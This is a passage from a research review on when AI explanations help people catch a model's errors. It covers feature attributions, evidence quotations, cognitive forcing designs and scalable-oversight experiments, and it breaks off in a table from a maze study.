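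Even with the evidence in front of them, people accepted about a third of the wrong answers. When the model was asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, it answered 30 and quoted a sentence giving 30 as the total for the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. The sentence refutes the answer, but it also repeats the words of the question next to the number 30, and many people accepted the answer. Most of the mistakes, 60 to 65%, involved passages that were merely plausible. For example, the model named Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and quoted a sentence that describes him as a Portuguese priest but doesn't mention adoption.

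González and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked because they told people something new. Highlights in a task such as labelling a film review mark text the reader can already see, whereas a Wikipedia passage adds facts the reader may not have known. *Explanations are a Means to an End* attributes all of an explanation's value to such added information.

An earlier experiment in *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) helps separate the effect of having the evidence from the effect of being shown where to look in it. Raters judged 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and every rater had the source passage. The explanations only marked how the question and the answer related to that passage. González and colleagues describe the resulting gains as marginal. Having a source to check seems to matter a lot, and help with finding the right place in it seems to matter less, at least when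 the passage is short.

#### A quiz with a computer teammate

In *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018), people played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears word by word and the clues get easier towards the end. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points if they are right and losing five if they are wrong. The computer searched Wikipedia and old questions for text that resembled the clues so far. It could show players three aids: its ten best guesses with scores, the matching text, and highlights on the words in the question that produced the match. Feng and Boyd-Graber switched each aid on and off at random, which gave eight combinations, and analysed 1,983 answers from 30 trivia enthusiasts and 600 from 30 crowd workers.

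The matching text was the most useful single aid for the crowd workers. One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War. The computer found a passage that gives this as Thoreau's reason for not paying, and three experts who saw it named *Civil Disobedience* before half the question had appeared. Without the passage, no expert answered correctly before 72% of the question had appeared.

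Highlighting, a kind of feature attribution, was the most useful single aid for the experts, which is some evidence against the claim that attributions seldom help. Fok and Weld could reply that an expert who sees which clues the computer matched can judge from memory whether they fit its guess, while a beginner can't. But the highlights may also have helped experts simply by drawing their attention to the best clue, so that they could solve the question themselves. Feng and Boyd-Graber didn't record where players looked, and they say they can't tell how much of a player's improvement came from using an aid.

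They also didn't report how the computer would have scored alone, so their results can't show complementary performance. This matters because similar systems had already beaten top players. The crowd workers became too trusting. With the aids, they interrupted about as early as the experts but got more answers wrong.

#### Conversations with a language model

The remaining two studies did find that people and models do better together than apart, but neither tested an explanation. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Participants could chat freely with an unreliable language model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group had exam questions on specialised subjects from the MMLU benchmark. The other had questions from the QuALITY collection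 about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story.

| Accuracy in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person and model together | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These gains are large, but they come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out the best unaided performer in each of the two groups of five because both were more accurate than the model. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could see which ways of questioning the model worked.

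Some participants did check answers. On the story questions, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text, or searched the text for an unusual term from the model's reply. On the exam questions, they had no source to consult, so they asked about the same point in different ways, restarted the conversation to see whether the answer would change, and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. Comparing a model's answers with each other isn't checking in the sense used here, because it still relies on the model. Yet the gain over the model alone was almost the same, 9.8 points without a source and 9.9 with one.

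That is only a modest problem for the claim that checkability is necessary, because different people answered different kinds of questions. The results on confidence fit the claim better. When people used the model, the average gap between how sure they were and how often they were right grew from 6 to 12 points on the exam questions. On the story questions, where they could look things up in the text, it shrank from 17 to 7. Access to the text may have helped people know when to trust the model, even if it didn't produce a larger gain in accuracy.

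Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They had 342 crowd workers answer some exam questions alone and others with one of four language models, which they could query freely. With the best model, workers got 69% right. A worker and a model together generally did better than either alone, but two of the models did better alone on questions about US foreign policy. The workers had no source to consult and were told not to use a search engine. No group saw the model's answers without its supporting text.

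A study can therefore have one of the two comparisons and lack the other, and all four do:

| Study | Answers with and without an explanation | Person and model together against each alone |
|---|---|---|
| González and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Feng and Boyd-Graber | Partly, through the eight combinations of aids | No, since the computer alone is missing |
| Bowman and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Yes |

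A defender of the table could say that this standard is too strict for conversations. When a person can ask a model anything, the answer and the explanation aren't sharply separated, and a quotation she requests helps her check as well as one that appears automatically. That is a fair reading of the story questions, but the results still show the value of the whole assistant, including all the facts it supplied, rather than the value of being able to check them.

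### Judging checkability after the results are known

Fok and Weld describe no procedure for choosing the studies or for deciding which explanations were checkable. They mention no independent raters and no criteria set before they looked at the results. A reader could therefore object that the table is circular, because people who already know that an explanation worked will tend to find something checkable about it.

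In many rows this hardly matters, because anyone would agree that a drawn path lets people check a maze and that a list of weights doesn't let them check whether a defendant will reoffend. It matters more for the exam questions in Lee and colleagues. One asks what percentage of people thought, before Richard Nixon resigned, that he should leave office, and offers 79, 98, 33 and 57. A worker who doesn't know the answer has no way to check the model's figure.

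One could still argue that she has a partial check. The system didn't give the model the four options, so if she asks the question in her own words and the reply matches one of them, the match is some evidence that the reply is right. This argument is reasonable and may be true, but it would be easy to invent a similar one for many of the explanations that failed, and nobody has had a reason to try.

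In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole passage, then tried to pick the right answer, and the arguments didn't help them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

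Fok and Weld class the arguments as uncheckable, but they class the experiment by Bowman and colleagues as checkable. Half of that experiment also used hard questions about long texts, with a time limit roughly modelled on these debate experiments. Without knowing the results, it would be hard to predict that Fok and Weld would class the two sets of texts differently.

There is a good reason for the distinction apart from the results. In a debate, one side always argues for the wrong answer and picks whatever evidence makes it look right. A genuine quotation can support a false conclusion if the sentence that undermines it is twenty pages away, so a reader who confirms the quotation learns little about the question. Someone chatting with a model can also ask a follow-up question when a quotation seems irrelevant. Still, the counter-arguments let the other side point out what was missing,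 which should have made checking easier, and they didn't help.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built image classifiers that compare a new photograph with labelled examples and show which patches match. People given these explanations were better at rejecting the classifiers' wrong answers than people given any other kind tested, including ordinary nearest neighbours, which are the most similar labelled examples. They also report that people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, on everyday images and on photographs of birds.

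Fok and Weld class this study as ambiguous. A person can compare the patches, and if the model has matched a beak with a twig, she has good reason to reject its answer. If it has matched two beaks, the answer may still be wrong, since related species can have similar beaks. By the graded standard, the explanation allows a partial and mostly one-sided check, like the maze with 90% of its path drawn, so the study should probably count as a sixth success.

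Reclassifying these borderline cases would affect the argument in very different ways. If the debate arguments are checkable, they are a checkable explanation that failed, which the argument allows but which weakens the graded claim. If the matching patches are checkable, they strengthen the argument. If they aren't, they show that checkability isn't necessary, because they produced complementary performance without it. Labeling such cases ambiguous is honest, but it also keeps the table free of the only kind of row that could refute the argument. Having raters who don't know the results judge whether the explanations are checkable would settle much of this with little effort.

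### Whether the kind of task explains the split

All five successes also involved puzzles or questions with settled answers, and in most of them the person and the model were good at different things. Feng and Boyd-Graber point out that a computer can memorise every poem and book, while people are better at combining clues and understanding wordplay. Perhaps teams do well on such tasks because their members complement each other, whether or not anyone can check the answers.

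Fok and Weld can answer part of this. A player who knows the wordplay and a computer that knows the poems could do better together, but they still need some way to decide whose answer to use, and an easy check is one way. Fok and Weld also don't treat the task as a rival explanation for the results, because they think checkability depends on the task as well as on what the model shows. This is consistent, but it means we can't tell from comparing a maze with a loan application whether a better explanation or an easier task made the difference.

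Comparisons within one task avoid the problem. The spoken evidence sentence beat the confidence score on the same questions, and the written passage beat the same passage read aloud. Matching patches beat whole photographs on the same classification tasks. All these results favour the graded claim and together are better evidence for it than the 29 rows.

Crosswords have a built-in check, because a suggested word has to fit the squares and agree with the letters that cross it. Lee and colleagues gave 350 crowd workers one of four language models to help with a puzzle. People rated the same model most helpful on all five puzzles, but its users got significantly more letters right than users of the other models on only one puzzle, and significantly fewer on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's fluent misinformation misled its users. Crossing letters can show that a suggestion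 is wrong but not that it's right, and they can't show even that until the crossing words are correct. No one solved the puzzles without a model, so the experiment can't show how much the letters helped. It does suggest that even an easy check won't necessarily keep people from being fooled.

### When the outcome depends on chance

In some tasks, people can't check the AI's answer, however good the explanation is. Fok and Weld attribute this to aleatoric uncertainty, the chance that remains even after accounting for all the available information. Their example is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

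Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and 70 of them won't reoffend. The most accurate prediction anyone can make from the files is that no defendant will reoffend, which is right for 70 of them. If the model predicts this, its 30 wrong predictions look exactly like its 70 right ones. An explanation can draw only on the same files, so it can't help anyone tell the wrong predictions from the right ones.

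Real files differ, but accuracy still has a ceiling. If *q* is the probability of the more likely outcome for a given file, no one who uses only the files can have an expected accuracy above the average of *q*. For example, if *q* is 0.9 for half of the defendants and 0.6 for the other half, the ceiling is 75%. If the model is 70% accurate, a perfect explanation could help a judge beat it by at most five percentage points. In a maze, where the ceiling is 100%, a person could beat an equally accurate model by up to thirty points.

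This makes the 21 negative rows harder to interpret. In a task with a low ceiling, even the best possible explanations would fail to produce complementary performance. Such a failure shows that the task is hard to improve on, as Fok and Weld say themselves, but it doesn't show that a different kind of explanation would have done better.

Some checks are still useful even when chance affects the outcome. If a model's explanation gives a defendant's age as 15 and the file lists it as 45, a clerk can spot the mistake in seconds. She still won't know whether he will reoffend, but she will know that the prediction rests on a false premise and deserves less trust. Her decision to set it aside is a good one by the strategy-graded standard that Fok and Weld prefer, whatever happens later. A judge who has interviewed the defendant may also know things that aren't in the file, which would increase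 the accuracy she could reach and give her a reason to overrule the model independent of its explanation.

Fok and Weld also claim that for most tasks, no method of explanation makes an answer easy to verify. They don't count or sample the tasks people actually use AI for, so the claim rests largely on the tasks researchers had chosen to study. Many of those involve predicting what someone will do or judging the tone of a text. The claim is convincing for these tasks, but much less so for looking up a fact.

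## Why feature attributions seldom expose a wrong answer

Feature attributions account for 19 of the 21 rows that Fok and Weld count as failures, so their case depends heavily on why attributions fail. Much of the reason is how attributions work.

### What an attribution measures

Attribution is simplest for a linear model, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) reproduces a fragment of a Yelp review, "used to be my favorite", from an earlier comparison of attribution methods. Suppose a model gives "favorite" a weight of +2.1, "my" +0.1, "used" −0.4 and the other two words 0. The total is 1.8, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.8), converts to an 86% chance that the fragment is positive. The weights are the attribution, and an interface might show them by colouring "favorite" bright green and "used" pale red.

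Most modern models don't simply add up weights, so researchers estimate each word's influence in other ways. LIME, a popular method, makes many copies of the text with random words missing and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the linear model's weights as the explanation. SHAP starts from a baseline, such as an empty text, and adds the words one at a time. A word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added, across all possible orders. Twenty words have more than two quintillion possible orders, so software estimates the average. Other methods measure how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in the input, or use the "attention" weights that some neural networks compute.

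None of these methods uses the correct answer, so the calculation is the same whether the model is right or wrong. The attribution in the example is accurate, since without "favorite" the score would drop to −0.3 and the model would call the fragment negative. But the model is wrong, because the reviewer is complaining. If the review had read "still my favorite", "favorite" would have had the same bright green highlight, and the model would have been right. A reader can tell the two cases apart only by reading the surrounding words, which she could have done without the highlight.

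An attribution can also be wrong about the model. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only these words could reveal the label, and the model reached over 97% accuracy. Yet these words received only 8.6% of its attention weights, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. A person looking at the highlights would not have guessed that the model relied on them. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that when a heatmap covers the object people would look at in an image, they may conclude that the network used the object even if it used something else.

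### Sensible reasons for wrong answers

The green "favorite" fits a pattern that Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong". The pattern is probably common because models learn words that usually accompany praise, and can fail when those words appear in a text that is negative for some other reason. The highlights then look much as they do when the model is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) show a book review that a model wrongly labelled positive, with 62.7% confidence. A highlight marked the most positive sentence, and they point out that a reader who saw only this highlight could easily stop there and miss the negative ending.

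A model can also be "right for the wrong reason". For example, the word "problems" can predict that a product review is positive, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had none. A reader who sees a model highlight "problems" and label the review positive may well reject a correct answer.

An odd highlight therefore only gives her a reason to doubt the answer, and Fok and Weld point out that she still has to solve the task from scratch. How useful that doubt is depends on how often the highlights look odd when the model is right. Suppose she and the model are both 80% accurate on a two-option task. In every 100 cases, the highlights look odd for 10 of the model's 20 wrong answers and for 10 of its 80 right ones. If she reverses the model's answer in those 20 cases, she fixes ten errors and creates ten new ones. If she solves them herself with her usual accuracy, she gets 16 right,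 which brings the total to 86% with the 70 right answers she accepted from the model.

She saves no time on the 20 suspicious cases but a lot on the other 80. A clue that doesn't show whether any particular answer is right could therefore still produce complementary performance. But the gain disappears if wrong answers look no odder than right ones.

### Highlights on reviews and comments

The experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who included both Fok and Weld, recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two of them, workers judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. The researchers chose reviews on which the model was 84% accurate, about as accurate as people working alone. They paid a bonus for scoring above 90%, so workers couldn't earn it by always accepting the model's answer. One group saw the model's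 answers with a confidence score. Others also saw LIME highlights, either for the recommended answer alone or for both answers, and some saw highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand.

On the beer reviews, workers scored 82% alone and 89% with the model's answers and confidence scores. Those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer scored 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding other kinds of highlights did not significantly raise accuracy either, on beer or book reviews.

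The confidence score was hard to improve on. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the model's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so a worker who read only those 25 carefully would have seen nearly all the errors.

On the beer reviews, highlights for the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, accuracy on the model's errors was 5% higher with highlights than with confidence scores alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these errors for themselves and so learned to rely on the model less. But the workers without highlights saw the same errors and got the same feedback, so this doesn't fully explain the difference. Highlights may sometimes help people catch errors that are already easy to see.

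The third task used 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, on which the model was 65% accurate and people 67%. The explanations were short written arguments, which the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves. Like the attributions, these arguments did no better than the confidence score and lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, so such failures aren't limited to attributions. Fok and Weld class the experiment as ambiguous because, in all three tasks, people and the model together beat either alone even without explanations.

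Bansal and colleagues also asked workers how they had used the model. Of those who mentioned the explanations, about 17% in the review tasks and 2% in the logic task said they used them to check the model. Around 30% in the review tasks used the highlights to read faster. The researchers suggest that few people checked the logic arguments because checking them took more effort, as the graded version of Fok and Weld's claim would predict.

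Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, used a model that was less accurate than people, so trusting it more could only make their answers worse. 54 people rated each of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Another 480 then estimated what share of the raters had found each comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges, such as "25% to 50%". The model's answer was right 37.5% of the time, and people without help were right 54.4% of the time.

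People who saw the model's answers scored 52.5%. When red highlights also marked the words the model had treated as toxic, they scored 52.4%, and they agreed with the model almost exactly as often as before. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The highlights cut the average time per comment from 11.9 seconds to 10.

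The model usually highlighted nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so when it missed an insult, readers usually saw an unmarked comment that gave them no reason to suspect an error. People who saw the highlights without the model's answers missed more toxic comments than people without help (35.3% against 27.6%) but raised fewer false alarms (13.3% against 17.9%). Carton and colleagues suspect that these readers concentrated on the highlighted words and neglected the rest. Highlights from a simple list of toxic words worked about as well as the model's own.

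Carton and colleagues also suggest that finding potentially offensive words was easy, but judging how others would take them was hard. A different kind of explanation may help with that judgment. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people written explanations of the social bias that a statement implied. Machine explanations improved their performance on hard toxic examples by 2.4%, and expert explanations by 7.2%. A moderator can compare the supposed implication with the statement itself, whereas a highlight only points to words she can already see. It is a reasonable guess that this caused the difference in results, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show it.

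The experiment by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues explained the model's answers with rules called anchors, which are more precise than a list of weights, though Fok and Weld list them as feature importance. An anchor names a few features that are enough to determine the model's answer, whatever the others are. For one defendant, it might name his age and his number of earlier offences. Each of the 300 participants judged 50 cases. Half predicted whether people had high incomes, with a model that averaged 84% accuracy, and half predicted whether defendants had reoffended within two years, with a model that averaged 69%.

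Adding the rules to the model's answers made no significant difference to accuracy in either task. Of the 200 people who saw the model's answers, only 14 did better than the model. Ten of them were predicting reoffending without explanations, and three were predicting it with them. These numbers are too small to show that the rules did harm, but they give no sign that the rules helped people do better than the model. Even an exact account of what was enough for the model to reach its answer doesn't show whether the answer was justified.

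### Heatmaps on photographs

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) directly measured how often people caught errors. They showed 320 crowd workers photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether each label was right. Some photographs came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and others showed 120 breeds of dog.

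One group saw no explanation. Two groups saw attribution heatmaps. One group's heatmaps came from GradCAM, which uses the network's internal signals, and the other's came from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Another group saw heatmaps from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object in a picture, so these contained no information about the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training photographs with the recommended label. In the results below, the classifier mislabeled half of the photographs.

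| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
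| Three similar photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Neither attribution method increased the share of wrong labels that people caught. For dogs, Extremal Perturbation reduced it by about nine percentage points. People caught the largest share of wrong dog labels with the heatmap that ignored the classifier, probably because, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, its poor quality made them reject more labels in general, including right ones.

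The heatmaps often covered the main object whether the label was right or wrong. In one example, the classifier labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. A heatmap over the bird doesn't help people catch that mistake, because the bird is the relevant part of the image in either case. Three photographs of lorikeets are much more useful, since lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack. For dogs, similar photographs made people worse at catching errors, presumably because most people can't tell closely related breeds apart.

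Heatmaps looked better when Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy for ImageNet photographs with the usual mix of correct and incorrect classifier labels, most of which are correct. Automatically accepting labels whenever the classifier's confidence was high enough gave the right decision 80.8% of the time. People shown the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people also shown heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. Fok and Weld's table lists the study as a failure, which seems too harsh for these photographs. However, the study can't establish complementary performance because nobody judged the photographs without the classifier's help.

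However, this gain doesn't show that attributions exposed errors. With GradCAM, people accepted 98% of correct high-confidence labels, up from 92%, but rejected 78% of wrong low-confidence labels, down from 79%. With Extremal Perturbation, they rejected 86% of those wrong labels. But people shown the heatmap that ignored the classifier rejected 83%, so most of the improvement may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than revealing what had influenced the classifier.

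### Faults in the model and faults in the answer

An attribution can still expose a glaring fault, like the lung cancer diagnosis that rested on an artefact outside the lung. Bansal and colleagues cite a similar case, in which doctors saw that a model for predicting the risk of dying from pneumonia treated a history of asthma as lowering that risk. The doctors suspected that the model had learned a misleading pattern from its data. However, they were looking at an explanation of the whole model rather than of a single prediction.

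That discovery is a check of the model, but it can also improve decisions about patients, mainly those with asthma. When a patient has asthma, his doctor has good reason to think that the predicted risk is too low, so she knows which way to adjust it, even though she still can't tell whether he will survive. This counts against the claim that explanations help only by letting people check answers, because she compared the model's reasoning with medical knowledge and didn't check the prediction itself. The example doesn't show that such discoveries are common enough to produce complementary performance.

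Chacha Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theory of when explanations can reveal errors. They distinguish the correct categories for a set of cases, the categories the model assigns, and the model's errors, where the two differ. They argue that without assumptions about what people already know, explanations can improve people's understanding only of how the model assigns categories. To recognise an error, a person also needs some knowledge of the correct categories. In the Yelp review, the highlight shows that "favorite" swayed the model, but the reader has to know that "used to" turns it into a complaint.

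Such knowledge isn't always enough. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) examined how people combine explanations with their own intuition on two prediction tasks. When the model was wrong, people who saw feature-based explanations were less accurate than people working alone, while people who saw similar examples were about as accurate as those working alone. People who saw examples also relied on the model more when it was right, and were more accurate overall than either the model or people working alone. The analysis was exploratory and didn't compare them with people who saw only the model's answers, so it can't show how much the examples added. It does suggest that examples helped people use their intuition more than attributions did.

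If Chen and colleagues are right, attributions should be most useful to someone who knows enough to recognise a bad reason but can't easily solve the task herself. There may be almost no such people for film or restaurant reviews, because anyone who can see that a highlight is misleading can usually judge the review. There may be many in medicine, where a doctor can be certain that an artefact outside the lung isn't a tumour and still be unsure about the rest of the scan. Bansal, Carton, Alufaisan and Nguyen all relied mainly on crowd workers, so their experiments are weak evidence about what a specialist could do with the same explanations.

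## Does success come from making people think harder?

An explanation can't help someone who doesn't think about it. The crowd workers who did no better with highlights may have had usable explanations but not thought much about them. If so, designers should focus more on how people read explanations than they do now, and a design that makes people think before they accept an answer should reduce overreliance even if the explanation stays the same.

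Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) make this argument in *To Trust or to Think*. They start from dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by fast, automatic thinking and only occasionally use slow, deliberate thinking, because it takes effort. Judging every explanation on its merits requires slow thinking, so people instead form an overall impression of how competent the model is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. An explanation can then increase trust regardless of what it contains.

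Doctors often make diagnostic errors because they put the evidence together badly, even though they have the knowledge they need. Cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requests to rule out an alternative, are meant to interrupt hasty judgement. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea to AI advice.

### Making people wait, click or answer first

In their experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten. A simulated model identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and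 gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each of four replacements.

Some people worked without the model. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the model was unsure. The remaining people used one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation.
- They had to give their own answer first, and could then change it.
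- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion and explanation to appear.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| Result | No model | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the model was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
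| Followed the model when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think harder reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, an effect size of 0.36, and more than tripled the share of the model's errors that they corrected. But they still did much worse on meals the model got wrong than people who had no model. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

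Forcing also left overall accuracy unchanged, which implies that a small loss on the three quarters of meals where the model was right roughly offset the large gain on the quarter where it was wrong. The figures imply that when the model was right, people chose correctly on about 72% of meals if they saw the explanation immediately and about 67% with forcing.

People may have corrected more errors because they examined the explanations more carefully, or because they worked out more of the answers themselves. The second possibility fits the numbers well. If someone ignored the explanations, copied the model on a random half of the meals and judged the other half as well as people without the model did, they would correct about 25% of the model's errors and choose correctly on about 70% of the meals it got right. Both figures are close to the results with forcing. The experiment can't rule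 out this possibility because Buçinca and colleagues had no group with forcing but no explanations.

The experiment still gives some support to the engagement account, because the explanation let people partly check the answer. If the model had failed to detect the rice on a plate, its list of ingredients would omit rice, and a person could notice this by comparing the list with the photograph. Yet people who were shown the explanation right away still followed most of the wrong suggestions. However, the check required some knowledge of nutrition, since a missing ingredient matters only if it has the most carbohydrates, and people without the model identified that ingredient less than half the time.

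Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the model was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the full task from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers worry that forcing mostly helps people who already do better. But the gains in choosing which ingredient to remove were similar, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. When the explanation was shown immediately, people with a high need for cognition also followed more of the wrong suggestions, 77% compared with 50% for the others.

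Participants found the forcing designs more complex. On the meals the model got wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. That could limit the use of these designs outside experiments. A commentator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* thinks professionals in medicine and law may tolerate them, but that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort.

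### Whether people take in the explanation

If forcing makes people think about an explanation, they should learn something from it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on a fact about food, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. People answered the first question alone, the second with help from a simulated model, and the third alone again. Improvement from the first question to the third measured how much they learned.

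Each score below is roughly the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. For comparison, the last column shows how much people learned when they were only told whether their answer was right.

| What people saw on the second question | Improvement on that question | Learning | Learning without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
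| The same, after giving their own answer (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

People learned from the explanation only when it came without a recommendation, and a repeat of that experiment with new participants gave the same pattern. Answering first, one of the forcing designs from the meal experiment, improved people's answers but led to no measurable learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know, rather than combine that knowledge with the explanation. That would fit the possibility that forcing mainly leads people to rely on their own judgement.

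The model was always right in these experiments, so they don't show whether any design helps people catch errors. The three designs were also tested in separate experiments, and green arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation in one experiment and to the recommended answer in the others. People may have learned more from the explanation partly because the arrows drew their attention to it.

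### Showing evidence for and against several answers

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that many systems should stop recommending a single answer. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the system may narrow down the options, but the person decides which to consider, and the system gives evidence for and against each.

In his example, a doctor has to choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion, and the system highlights the three most likely. If she considers basal cell carcinoma, the system shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then compare this evidence with the evidence for and against melanoma.

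Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the usual one-sided advice. After the 30 seconds, the person still sees only the case for the recommendation. He also warns against treating intuition as a fault to overcome, since experts often use it well. In a study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an early answer and then looked for evidence against it, which is close to checking.

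His paper reports no experiment, and he concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. In a later test, *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that showing people evidence for and against each option made their decisions more accurate than showing them a recommendation. It also reduced reliance on the model, with a small increase in underreliance. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of thinking harder, because people also saw evidence against the model's preferred answer, which could have helped them refute it.

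This approach takes effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. The paper describes the approach as most suitable for important decisions that leave time to explore the options.

### Choosing whether to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, agree that people often don't engage with explanations, but they treat this as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one, and don't think it is inevitable. People can solve the task alone, check the model's answer, or accept it without checking. They weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of a right answer, and accept answers without checking when that seems the best tradeoff.

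A calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows how little a check may be worth to her. If a right answer has value *b* and the model is right with probability *p*, accepting its answer without checking is worth *pb* on average. A check can add at most (1 − *p*)*b*, even if it always leads her to the right answer. If the model is 80% accurate, checking makes sense only if she values the effort it takes at less than a fifth of what a right answer is worth. As models become more accurate, checks have to take less effort for people to bother with them.

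This could explain why so many explanations have made no difference. Working through the ingredients on a list, for example, takes about as much effort as judging the meal from the photograph. Vasconcelos and colleagues also apply their account to forcing, suggesting that it makes blind acceptance harder. Forcing can also make thinking less of a burden, because someone who has to wait 30 seconds for a suggestion loses no time by thinking about the meal while they wait.

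### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, which let them vary the difficulty of solving and the difficulty of checking separately. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. Easy mazes were 10 cells on each side, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50.

A simulated model chose a maze exit and was right 80% of the time, compared with 83.5% for people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the model's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path ran through a wall. Participants were told whether they were right during practice, but not during the test.

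The table gives the main differences in overreliance. A positive number means people accepted more wrong answers in the first condition than in the second. The numbers are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points, and their size suggests they are differences in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes. On that scale, 1.74 means someone who would accept half of the wrong answers without a highlighted path would accept about 15% with one.

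| Study | Comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium mazes against easy ones, answer only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| 1 | Answer only against highlighted path, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | The same, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
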